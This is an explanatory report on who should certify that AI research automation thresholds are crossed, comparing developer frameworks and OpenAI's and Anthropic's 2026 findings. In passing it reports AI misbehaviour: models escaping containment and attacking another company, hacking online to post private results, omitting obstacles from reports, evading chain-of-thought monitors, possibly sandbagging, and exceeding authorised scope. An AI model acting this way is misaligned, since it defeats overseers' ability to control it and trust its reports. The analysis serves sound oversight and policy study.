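# Who certifies that an AI research automation threshold has been crossed

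## What a research automation threshold is, and what certifying one involves

AI research automation means AI systems doing AI research and development work that people used to do, such as writing and debugging training code, designing and running experiments, and reading the results. A research automation threshold is a level of capability or acceleration that a company or government sets in advance, along with the precautions required once a model reaches it. A certifier is a body that decides whether a model has reached the threshold, and whose decision others accept as settling the question. So far, AI companies have mostly made this decision about their own models. Most recently, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a report on the model's tests and safeguards, placed GPT-6.2 Astra at the lower of the company's two levels.

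Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) for every workday of human labour in mid-August 2026. By its own metrics, the company had also reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which does well-defined research tasks under human direction. Its next goal, for March 2028, is a system that can set its own research questions. Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI speeds up the development of later AI, which speeds it up further. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI as saying that the fully autonomous form of this loop "is not happening today".

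### Why precautions attach to it

The main worry is speed. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets the company's risk levels, describes a future in which new capabilities and risks appear faster than its staff can identify and contain them, and people might lose control of the AI system itself. If a company releases a new generation of models every few weeks, it has only that long to find the problems in each one.

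Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for automated research in any field where fast progress could threaten international security, such as AI, energy, robotics or weapons. The company tests only for AI research, partly because it is easier to assess and partly because speeding it up could quickly bring on all the other threats. By the time a model reaches the threshold, AI systems may be doing much of the research behind the risk assessments, and may be good at deception. Anthropic therefore wants analysts to consider the possibility that AI systems have tampered with the evidence.

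Developers began writing such thresholds down only recently. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and has since counted twelve developers with one. These policies began as voluntary promises, but governments have started to build on them. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to show how its practices line up with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and with the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act.

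### What the three companies wrote down

The wordings below come from version 2 of OpenAI's framework (April 2025), version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy (July 2026) and version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026). In August, OpenAI said it was rewriting its framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical levels, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Google calls its thresholds "critical capability levels" and defines each as the minimal set of capabilities a model needs to open a path to severe harm.

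| Company and level | What must be true | What it measures | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Impact "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", against a 2024 baseline | Help to staff | Security controls at the company's High standard |
| OpenAI, Critical | Fully automated AI research, shown by "a superhuman research-scientist agent", or by the model causing a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, "sustainably for several months" | What the model can do, or the pace of progress | A halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards and security controls |
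| Anthropic, substitution test | Models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", at a cost within a factor of 5 | What the model can do | Security research, logging of AI development, alignment assessments, an externally reviewed risk report |
| Anthropic, acceleration test | The company observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in aggregate AI capabilities; automation is plausibly a substantial cause; the trend points to still more acceleration | The pace of progress | The same |
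| Google, acceleration level | Models speed up machine learning research enough to raise the risk of severe harm, absent mitigation | The pace of research | Security measures; safeguards before external or high-risk internal use; development may go on |
| Google, automation level | Models do machine learning research in place of people, to a degree that raises the same risk | What the model can do | The same |

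AI can easily make researchers more productive without speeding up progress to the same degree. Researchers who get their code written twice as fast may still have to wait for the same chips to run their experiments. Anthropic cautions in a footnote that doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress. When it amended the text in April 2026, it explained that readers of version 3.0 could not tell whether "doubling" referred to AI capabilities or to researchers' productivity. The current wording refers to capabilities.

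Doubling the rate of progress squares the yearly gain. In Anthropic's illustration, computing power triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling that rate fits two such years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). OpenAI's Critical test requires the same progress in a fifth of the time, which is five times the rate. Sustained for a full year on Anthropic's illustrative baseline, that rate would produce a gain of about 59,000-fold (9⁵). OpenAI requires it for only several months, but its threshold is still much higher than Anthropic's.

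One model can therefore cross one company's threshold and not another's. If progress has run at two and a half times its old pace for six months, automation is plausibly the reason, and the trend is still upward, that would meet Anthropic's acceleration test but fall well short of OpenAI's fivefold test. If a model helps every researcher as much as a good mid-career engineer would but raises the overall pace by only a third, OpenAI would have to classify it as High, while it would fall below Anthropic's threshold. An agent that outperforms the best human scientists but costs twenty times their pay would count as Critical under OpenAI's first indicator but fail Anthropic's substitution test because of its price.

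Certifying a threshold involves judging what caused research to speed up, as well as by how much. AI-attributable acceleration is the part of a speed-up that comes from AI doing research, not from more people, money or computing power. OpenAI's wording requires the model to be "causing" the faster improvement. Anthropic requires only that a substantial contribution be plausible, which is much easier to show than causation when a company has also hired hundreds of people and opened a new data centre that year.

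The thresholds also refer to particular workplaces. OpenAI's High level concerns its own researchers, and Anthropic's substitution test concerns Anthropic's. The same model might transform one laboratory and add little to another that already had good tools, so a finding at one company does not carry over to another.

### Measurement, determination and declaration

Certifying that a threshold has been crossed involves three separate jobs. Measurement is gathering evidence on how much a model can automate or speed up AI research. Determination is a named body's formal finding on whether the threshold has been crossed. Declaration makes that finding public or gives it legal effect. In a drink-driving trial before a jury, different parties do these three jobs. A forensic laboratory measures the alcohol in a blood sample, the jury finds whether the driver was over the limit, and the judge enters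 the conviction.

An AI company usually handles measurement, determination and declaration itself. OpenAI's staff write a Capabilities Report on whether a model has crossed a threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews it, together with a report on safeguards, and recommends to the leadership whether the model is safe enough to deploy, according to OpenAI's description of the process when it updated its framework. The company then publishes its findings with the release. In a cybersecurity case in August 2026, OpenAI carried out all three steps, the last two within about a day. It announced that test results and expert assessments had led it "to conclude last night" that it could not rule out Critical capabilities.

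Deciding whether a threshold has been crossed takes judgement as well as test scores, which is why it matters who decides. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it cannot yet give highly specific detail on which evaluations will determine this, and Google expects its assessments to involve "some level of subjective analysis".

Splitting the jobs also makes clear what an outside body does. For GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, outside organisations tested for biological and cyber risks and for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on tests. None tested for self-improvement, according to *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique on a discussion forum. In the areas they did test, the outside organisations supplied measurements and OpenAI decided the rating.

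### Who could certify, and what to ask of them

Developers are the obvious candidates, since they already rate their own models. Outside assessors could also certify a crossing, either by testing a finished model or as embedded assessors, who work inside a developer with access to non-public models, data or staff. A panel of experts could weigh the evidence and vote. Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models for some other dangers and could take on this one. The European Commission could make a finding under the AI Act, with advice from a scientific panel. A legislature could pass a statute declaring that a threshold has been crossed, or a president could do so by order. Courts could review anyone else's finding or reach their own in a lawsuit.

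Anthropic does not regard self-certification as the best final arrangement, and writes in its policy that third parties should probably decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and which arguments are good enough. This does not settle which third parties should decide. Five questions help compare the candidates: who holds the evidence, who gains from the answer, what standard of proof applies, how quickly the finding comes, and who can overturn it.

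Developers hold most of the evidence on whether a threshold has been crossed. Google reserves the right to judge its research levels partly by its own record of speeding up its research, because it considers no outside group likely to put more effort into machine learning research. The reasoning is fair, but it means that outsiders cannot collect the best evidence. A recent proposal by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, for capability thresholds shared by all developers has the same problem. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, they suggest using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, notes that OpenAI's published perplexity figures come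 from its internal code and that third parties cannot verify them. Without the evidence, outsiders can do little more than complain. When an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and attacked another company in July 2026, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, quoted by Fortune (2026), argued that if this was not Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI "needs to say much more about what's going on and how this threshold works".

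A Critical finding on self-improvement obliges OpenAI to stop developing the model, so making that finding goes against the company's own interests. The forum critique concludes from this that laboratories should not make these determinations at all. The August cybersecurity finding is weak evidence against that conclusion. OpenAI published it and paused work despite its interest in continuing, but outsiders cannot see any similar admissions that a company decided against making. Other possible certifiers have interests too. A government may want its national champion to keep going, and an assessor may want to be invited back.

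The same facts could lead to three different verdicts depending on whether the standard of proof is "cannot rule out", "plausible" or "causing". If the evidence is inconclusive, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof.

Delay matters more here than for most official findings. OpenAI's example of fivefold acceleration is a generational improvement in four weeks. If confirmation takes three months of observation at that pace, three new generations of models will have arrived before the finding is made. The companies have partly planned for this. OpenAI labels the superhuman researcher a leading indicator and the clock-time test a lagging one, Anthropic's wording covers acceleration it expects as well as acceleration it observes, and Google sets "alert thresholds" meant to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. A finding made in any of these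 ways comes earlier but is less certain.

Last, somebody may need to correct a false alarm or a missed crossing. At OpenAI, the leadership can approve or reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations on safeguards, and a board committee oversees those decisions, but both are inside the company. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis on Substack, finds that Google also relies on internal judgement, with limited external accountability. A developer can also undo a finding without disputing it, by rewriting the threshold. Anthropic has revised its policy four times since February 2026, and OpenAI is revising its framework just as its models come up against the levels in it. There may be good reasons for every change, since the early wordings were vague and the science is new.

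## OpenAI's rating of its own model GPT-6.2 Astra

On 17 November 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, its new top model, and GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper one for everyday work. In the system card published the same day, OpenAI rated Astra High and Sol below High for AI self-improvement, the category of its framework that covers AI research automation. OpenAI rated both models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical capabilities, its other two categories, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

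OpenAI had not rated any earlier release High for self-improvement. When it launched o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, the first models it assessed under version 2 of its framework, it placed both below High in all three categories (OpenAI, 2025). By July 2026, it was treating all three GPT-5.6 models as High for cybersecurity and for biology and chemistry, but it found that none of them reached High for self-improvement (OpenAI, *GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra, released that September, must also have been below High for self-improvement, since OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra, released about ten weeks later, its first external model at that level.

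### The five tests

OpenAI used five tests to assess the category. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the card in his newsletter thezvi, reproduces the company's descriptions of them.

| Test | Stage | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Initial | Find out why real OpenAI research experiments failed, from their code and logs |
| KernelGen 1P | Initial | Write a kernel, a small program that performs one calculation, that runs faster on an OpenAI chip than a reference version and gives the same output |
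| NanoGPT | Secondary | Cut the time it takes to train a small language model from scratch to a set level of accuracy |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Secondary | Make an already trained language model better at a given task through further training, within a fixed budget of time and computing power |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Secondary | Train and refine a machine learning model on data from a competition; OpenAI scores its predictions on examples it held back and ranks them against reference solutions |

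Judging by the stage names, the first two tests screen a model and the other three examine it more fully. An engineer might finish an Initial Stage task in one sitting. The Secondary Stage tasks require a model to try something, measure the result and try again, which is closer to how AI research works.

Each test has an answer that OpenAI can check, such as a running time or an accuracy score. The High level is broader and requires the model to give every researcher the help of a mid-career engineer. Such engineers also interpret vague requests, notice when a result looks wrong and talk colleagues out of bad ideas, and none of the five tests covers much of that work. Doubling a kernel's speed also does not show how much time the team saved that month. Someone at OpenAI therefore has to judge whether a model with these scores meets the definition. Mowshowitz does not think the tests give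 a great picture by themselves, but considers them good enough when combined with experience using the model inside the company.

He was most struck by the gain on NanoGPT, which he calls a huge jump. He takes it as a sign of how fast AI can go from helping a little with a task to helping a lot once it gets good enough. If the same is true of other research tasks, one release can score well below a threshold and the next well above it, with little warning in between.

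Sol's rating below the High threshold is harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that Sol comes within half a point of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark, at about a fifth of the cost. OpenAI also says that many of its employees use Sol as their default model. The definition of High concerns help to the whole research staff, and a cheap model that people run all day could easily provide more help than a better model they save for hard problems. Astra's lead may still be real, since Mowshowitz notes substantial differences between the two on a number of tests. But OpenAI rates each model separately, even though its researchers use them together.

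Negative findings are also less reliable than positive ones if a model underperforms on tests, because underperformance can only lower a score. OpenAI reports in the card that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness (detecting that it was being tested) than GPT-6 Astra did. Mowshowitz suspects that the model underperformed on some biology tests for this reason, though he offers this only as the best fit to the data. Underperformance would not undermine the model's High rating, but it could undermine OpenAI's implied finding that the model is not yet Critical.

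### From the scores to a rating

Under OpenAI's written procedure, its Safety Advisory Group reviews the staff's Capabilities Report and the leadership decides. OpenAI has described the group's role differently for different models. For o3 and o4-mini, it wrote that the group reviewed the results and "determined" that the models fell short of High. For GPT-6.2, it wrote "we determined", without singling out the group in its statement of the finding.

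OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published a day after the launch, explains how a model moves from research to internal use and then to release. Before each move, the model has to pass a safety review of whether the protections are sufficient for what it can do and what it can reach. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Read literally, "may" makes the group's review optional, though it could just be loose drafting in a blog post. Still, a company that certifies its own models should be able to name the person or body that made the final decision on a particular rating.

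It is also disputed whether the team that starts the procedure still exists. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI denies this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the newspaper is right, OpenAI made its first High finding in this category four months after disbanding the team that specialised in such findings.

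OpenAI seems to use different standards of proof for different categories. In July, it was "treating" its GPT-5.6 models as High for cybersecurity and biology, a precautionary wording, and in August it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in an unreleased model. For self-improvement, it has stated each time that a model does or does not reach the level. Sol nearly matches Astra at coding, and might well have been rated High if OpenAI had asked whether it could rule that level out.

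OpenAI can overturn a finding by correcting its own card, and it keeps a dated change log with each card. On 22 September 2026, for instance, it recorded in the log for GPT-6 Astra that it had revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a set of medical evaluations, because it had run the earlier tests with a wrong setting. Outsiders can use the log to see when OpenAI changes its evidence, but not to force a change.

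### What the rating changed

In passages that Mowshowitz quotes from the card, OpenAI describes two ways a model this good at research could do harm. First, it could corrupt the research that later decisions depend on by altering test results, generating bad training data, planting weaknesses in research software or misleading researchers about how an experiment went. Such work might look ordinary and pass human review, then compromise the safety measures for future models. Second, research agents could get hold of things they have no permission to use, such as passwords or model weights, the files that make up a trained model.

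Some of the card's other results are relevant to the first danger. Both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. An agent that doesn't mention a broken experiment misleads its researcher, whatever the cause of the omission. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

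OpenAI writes that, beyond the security controls the framework requires at High, it has expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour, strengthened containment for internal training and testing, and tightened access to the less restricted versions of Astra. It also trains its frontier models without live internet access and monitors every internal deployment where a model can use tools. Teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of the containment system so that the company can find its weaknesses first.

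Very little of this seems to depend on the self-improvement rating. OpenAI says the changes to its containment and monitoring began after its agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, in July. It also applied what it calls its "strongest safeguards yet" to both GPT-6.2 models, although Sol is below High for self-improvement. Both models are at Critical for cybersecurity, so OpenAI would presumably need these protections anyway. Mowshowitz similarly remarks that OpenAI was already going to guard against biological and cyber risks. He thinks the self-improvement tests matter mainly for predicting what comes next and deciding how to act. He grants that the company's precautions "are not nothing", but does not expect them to be enough if it mattered most.

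### "Externally"

OpenAI describes GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model at High that it is "deploying externally". The dangers it describes from research automation can both arise before the model has any customers, on the first day that a researcher gives it a task. For most other dangers, release matters more, because a criminal cannot misuse a model that only OpenAI's staff can reach.

Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* explains how a model could sabotage research without doing anything dramatic, by fudging numbers, burying an inconvenient result or steering researchers towards dead ends. It also reports that OpenAI had raised the share of its computing power used to write internal AI code a hundredfold in six months. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the July escape to a new aircraft crashing during a test flight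 onto people who were not passengers.

OpenAI used both GPT-6.2 models internally, under controls similar to those for outside users, before it published its rating. The public therefore learned the rating at the end of the period when it was most relevant.

The phrase also allows for an earlier internal model at High, and it could cover at least two. One is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided in September not to release. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what it had done, according to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing the model internally. The other is an unreleased model that made headlines in May 2026 for disproving the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a claim in geometry. OpenAI later took it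 offline temporarily after it, among other things, hacked its way onto the internet to post benchmark results it was supposed to keep private.

Neither explanation concerned the model's skill at AI research, so neither shows that OpenAI had already rated a model High. But either model could have met the level without making the November statement false. A system card accompanies a release, so a model kept inside the company might cross the threshold without a public finding. OpenAI could disclose such a finding before release. Its August announcement on cybersecurity, for example, concerned a model it had not yet released.

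### Cost, publicity and regulation

OpenAI stands to both lose and gain from a finding in this category, so its honesty is hard to judge from the result alone.

The losses are time and computing power. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20% more computing power. The company acknowledges that its requirements slow down releases. Precautions on internal models also slow its own research. When OpenAI took the mathematics model offline, an employee who posts as roon called this a good sign for safety because it came "at expense to internal acceleration", in a comment reproduced in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* (Mowshowitz). A developer therefore gives up more by restricting a model that is better at speeding up research.

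But a High rating is also publicity, because a company that gives one is announcing that its model works like a capable research engineer, and plenty of customers would pay for that. In its launch post, OpenAI called GPT-6.2 Astra the best model in the world for scientists and advertised its cleaner code. It also priced the model 20% below GPT-6 Astra, at $8 per million tokens (fragments of text) that a customer sends and $40 per million that the model writes. EconoTimes made the rating its headline the next morning. OpenAI knows that people can take admissions of danger for self-promotional hype. Mowshowitz writes that this worry led it to keep its report on the misbehaving mathematics model off its official social media account. He thinks the worry was plausible and the decision right.

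The public High rating also supports OpenAI's case for regulation by giving lawmakers a concrete reason to consider it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* argues that governments should require laboratories to track and report signs of recursive self-improvement. Kumari's *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has written that voluntary frameworks like the company's could eventually have to become widely mandated standards, possibly involving outside auditors, governments or international bodies.

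OpenAI's proposed rules, however, would leave the decision with developers. The company wants international standards with common measures of progress towards self-improvement, and rules on human oversight that would trigger an immediate review. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026), OpenAI does not intend the standards to license models, require testing before release or approve models. National governments would choose whether to write the standards into law. Business Today reports that OpenAI wants them to supply "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". Developers could still be the ones to judge whether their evidence met those definitions.

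The balance between these interests changes with the level. OpenAI could launch Astra on the day it published the High rating, which mostly required safeguards it already needed and also served as advertising. At Critical, the framework would require OpenAI to halt development, and the publicity would not make up for that. OpenAI deserves some credit for the November rating, but the rating is poor evidence of what the company would do if the honest answer were Critical. Its August pause over cybersecurity is better evidence, but both GPT-6.2 models have since gone on sale with a Critical rating in that category, so such a rating can end up only delaying a release.

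### The case for letting OpenAI decide

OpenAI has the models, logs and staff needed for the rating. Internal Research Debugging uses records of the company's failed experiments, and KernelGen 1P runs on the company's own chip, so outsiders could not repeat either test unless OpenAI gave them access. They would also need access to its records of how often its agents finish research tasks without help. Mowshowitz thinks the tests need to be supplemented by the experience of using the model every day, which only insiders have. Anyone else applying the High level would also have to start by asking OpenAI's researchers.

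Self-certification is also fast. OpenAI published its finding when it launched GPT-6.2 Astra. An outside body that first had to negotiate access, learn the company's systems and run its own tests might not have reported until after the next Astra model was released.

The threshold is vague enough that OpenAI could have put off this rating for one more release by writing "does not reach High", and few outsiders would have been able to object. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of OpenAI, gives it credit for "admitting this rather than dodging".

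All of this supports having OpenAI do the measuring, but it gives less support to having OpenAI also decide whether the threshold has been crossed. A laboratory can provide evidence that only it can produce and let someone else make that decision. OpenAI would not need to provide much for three of the five tests. NanoGPT, PostTrainBench Lite and MLE-Bench Revised, as OpenAI describes them, involve training small models or working with competition data, so an outside group with access to Astra and enough computing power could run something very similar.

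Outsiders did run tests in the other two categories, biology and cybersecurity, and some of them disagreed with OpenAI. The company's own biology tests showed very little progress since GPT-6 Astra, but Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses, according to Mowshowitz's review. In cybersecurity, Britain's AI Security Institute placed GPT-6.2 Astra at the frontier, while the testing firm Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz names no outside tester for self-improvement. METR and the non-profit Redwood Research had spent three weeks inside OpenAI in the summer, but they examined its monitoring system and finished in August. Somebody must have misjudged the new model's biology skills, since the results conflict, but there is no second set of results that could reveal a similar error about its research skills.

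### Whether the Critical level would work

The forum critique of OpenAI's "red line" objects that the company would certify the Critical level itself. The November card offers limited support for this objection, since OpenAI chose the tests, made the finding and published it, as it would for Critical.

Another objection is that the Critical level would take effect too late, since after months of fivefold progress the models responsible would already have built their successors. The High level is supposed to give earlier warning, and in November it did come before any finding of Critical, but no one knows how much earlier the warning would be. In cybersecurity, OpenAI was treating its best released models as High in July 2026, and by August it could not rule out Critical for the next one. If self-improvement moved at a similar pace, the company would have a few weeks between the warning and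 the halt. OpenAI's leading indicator, the superhuman research-scientist agent, helps only if someone tests for it.

The most serious problem is measurement. The table of contents of OpenAI's card lists separate evaluations for the Critical level in biology and in cybersecurity. For self-improvement, it lists evaluations for High and a set of "additional informational assessments", but none specifically for Critical. This may be because OpenAI regards Critical as a long way off, or because the level is difficult to test. In cybersecurity, a model can demonstrate Critical capability by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. No equally clear demonstration exists to show that a model is a superhuman research scientist, and none of the five tests requires a model to choose a research question and pursue it.

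The fivefold test requires measuring the pace of progress, and GPT-6.2 shows how hard that is. Astra's two most recent releases came about ten weeks apart. That would be the fivefold pace if OpenAI had needed fifty weeks for a comparable improvement in 2024, but if it had needed twenty-six, the pace would be only 2.6 times as fast, about half of what the test requires. Choosing between these figures requires deciding what counts as a comparable improvement. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on one test of professional work and 9 percentage points higher on one of scientific work, and it is not obvious whether this amounts to a "generational" improvement. Release dates are also an unreliable measure of pace, because OpenAI held back a whole model between the two releases.

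The card includes OpenAI's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI designed to compare models' capabilities on a common scale. Mowshowitz found that it had too few data points to show whether the new models were on the earlier trend or above it. It also showed only a very small gap between Astra and Sol, which OpenAI had placed on opposite sides of the High threshold. An index that barely separates those two models could hardly show that progress had become five times as fast, and it could not show that AI was the cause.

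## Findings by Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and who bears the burden of proof

A week before OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High, Anthropic disclosed that it had crossed its own research automation threshold. On 10 November 2026, it amended the prospectus for its planned share offering to say that it had met its acceleration test, which requires the rate of progress in AI capabilities to double. A day earlier, it had reported in a system card that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the test. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, considers the two findings compatible because the card covers only Mythos 5.2, while the prospectus looks ahead to future models. Both findings followed a year of negative ones, in which Anthropic had expressed less and less confidence.

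### Tests, surveys and a trend line

Anthropic tests its models on research tasks, but the models have become too good for many of these tests to be useful. The forum user wunan, discussing the card for Claude Opus 4.5, noted that Anthropic described all its AI research tests as close to saturation, the point at which models score so near the maximum that a test no longer separates a strong model from a stronger one. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that the company's best task-based tests had saturated by August 2026, and that Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low" with noticeably less conviction. Harder tests are also nearing saturation. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the new card as saying that Mythos 5.2 solves "a clear majority" of an internal set of research tasks that represent about a month of unpublished academic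 work.

The company also asks its staff how much the models help. Heavy users of Opus 4.5 reported a median gain of 2 times and a mean of over 3. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 employees was that Mythos Preview, a later model, multiplied their output by four, though Anthropic thought the real number a bit lower, as The Decoder reported. By October, staff using the best internal model put themselves at about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

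These answers are weak evidence about the pace of progress. Reported productivity rose severalfold while Anthropic's main estimates of the pace stayed below 2x. Employees have to guess how long their work would have taken without AI, and METR has found that people are bad at this. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it recommended a bigger sample and more granular answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative answer. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which took Anthropic's planned corrections into account, METR no longer objected to how the company presented its evidence but still wanted a better survey.

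METR's larger criticism of the February report was that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. Neither a staff survey about whether a model can replace a researcher nor a measure of output per researcher can settle whether such acceleration is happening. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated from the growth in Anthropic's code that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagree, and a doubling of output would not show that capabilities were improving twice as fast.

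Like OpenAI, Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, built from benchmark scores, and uses it to estimate the pace of AI progress. This index is separate from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which rates how much of its research Claude leads. According to Mowshowitz, a gain of five points roughly doubles a model's chance of success at a given task. To estimate acceleration, an analyst picks a date when the trend may have changed, fits a straight line to the scores on each side, and divides the later slope by the earlier one.

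Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published on 7 April, reported a large jump in scores on many benchmarks. Whether the acceleration crossed Anthropic's threshold depends heavily on the date chosen for the break in the trend. With the break at Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86 times, which is below the threshold. With the break at Opus 4.6, released two months before Mythos Preview, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, or 4.28 times, which is more than double the threshold. Two months of releases are a poor basis for inferring a lasting trend, so the lower figure was safer, but the choice was a matter of judgement.

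### From "not crossed" to "met"

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic assessed | Evidence on the pace of progress | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | 1.86 or 4.28 times the earlier slope, depending on the break | Not crossed |
| July | Opus 5 | Research skills comparable to those of Mythos 5 | Not crossed |
| August | Models up to 15 July | Less than 2 times, in the public report | Not crossed |
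| 22 September | Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times | Not crossed |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 | 1.88 times | Not crossed, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Future models and the overall pace | Forecasts, partly unpublished | Met |

In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic gave two short reasons for its finding: the model was not close to substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers, and it did not cross the threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration". The first reason has held up since. Even in November, METR thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate Anthropic's research, and Mowshowitz, who disputes the rest of the finding, agrees.

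The second reason was already doubtful in August. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in a private version of the same report was just below 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, though it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which read both versions, calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the threshold already. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking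 they had not.

The people with the best evidence largely agreed with Anthropic's finding but disputed how the company had presented it. A reader of the public report would have thought a crossing much less likely than Anthropic did in private.

For Opus 5.5 in September, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times and again found the threshold unmet. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz traces the estimate's rise to about 1.7 in the card for a Haiku model and about 1.9 by early November. The last increase came from adding recent internal models to the data. With only the released models, an analyst could still argue that capabilities had jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise improved at their old pace. Outsiders who tracked every public release could therefore have reached the wrong conclusion.

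Anthropic had itself described the Mythos leap as a one-time jump, but in the Mythos 5.2 card it wrote that "a change of slope" now fitted the scores better. A one-time jump could come from a single good idea, after which progress returns to its old rate. A steeper slope is better evidence that continuing the trend would probably bring still more acceleration, which Anthropic's test also requires.

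Zinner compared the three versions of the prospectus and found that it changed twice in the same period. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it admitted that this had already happened and said that it might "imminently" meet the threshold, though it had not designated any current model as exceeding it. On 10 November, it removed the sentence about current models and reported a determination "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

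Anthropic could do this because its policy also counts acceleration that it expects, so it does not have to wait for a sustained trend. But outsiders can hardly check the forecasts, since Anthropic has not said publicly which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects from them or when. Anthropic redacted forecasts for future models, among other material, from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

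### Whether Mythos 5.2 had already crossed

Mowshowitz thinks the November card is wrong. Anthropic's estimate of 1.88 has a 95% confidence interval of 1.62 to 2.28, and 32 of the company's 100 refits of the trend gave 2 or more. Because the threshold is 2, he argues that nobody could rule out a crossing from these numbers, so Anthropic must treat the model as having crossed. Ajeya Cotra of METR also reads her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy as showing that the company has passed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

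The numbers rule out a confident negative finding, and Anthropic admitted that it was uncertain. But they do not show that a crossing was likely, since the ratio was below 2 in 68 of the 100 refits. The refits also understate the uncertainty, because choosing different benchmarks or models would change the central estimate. METR's own figure was 1.9, but it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative choices and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

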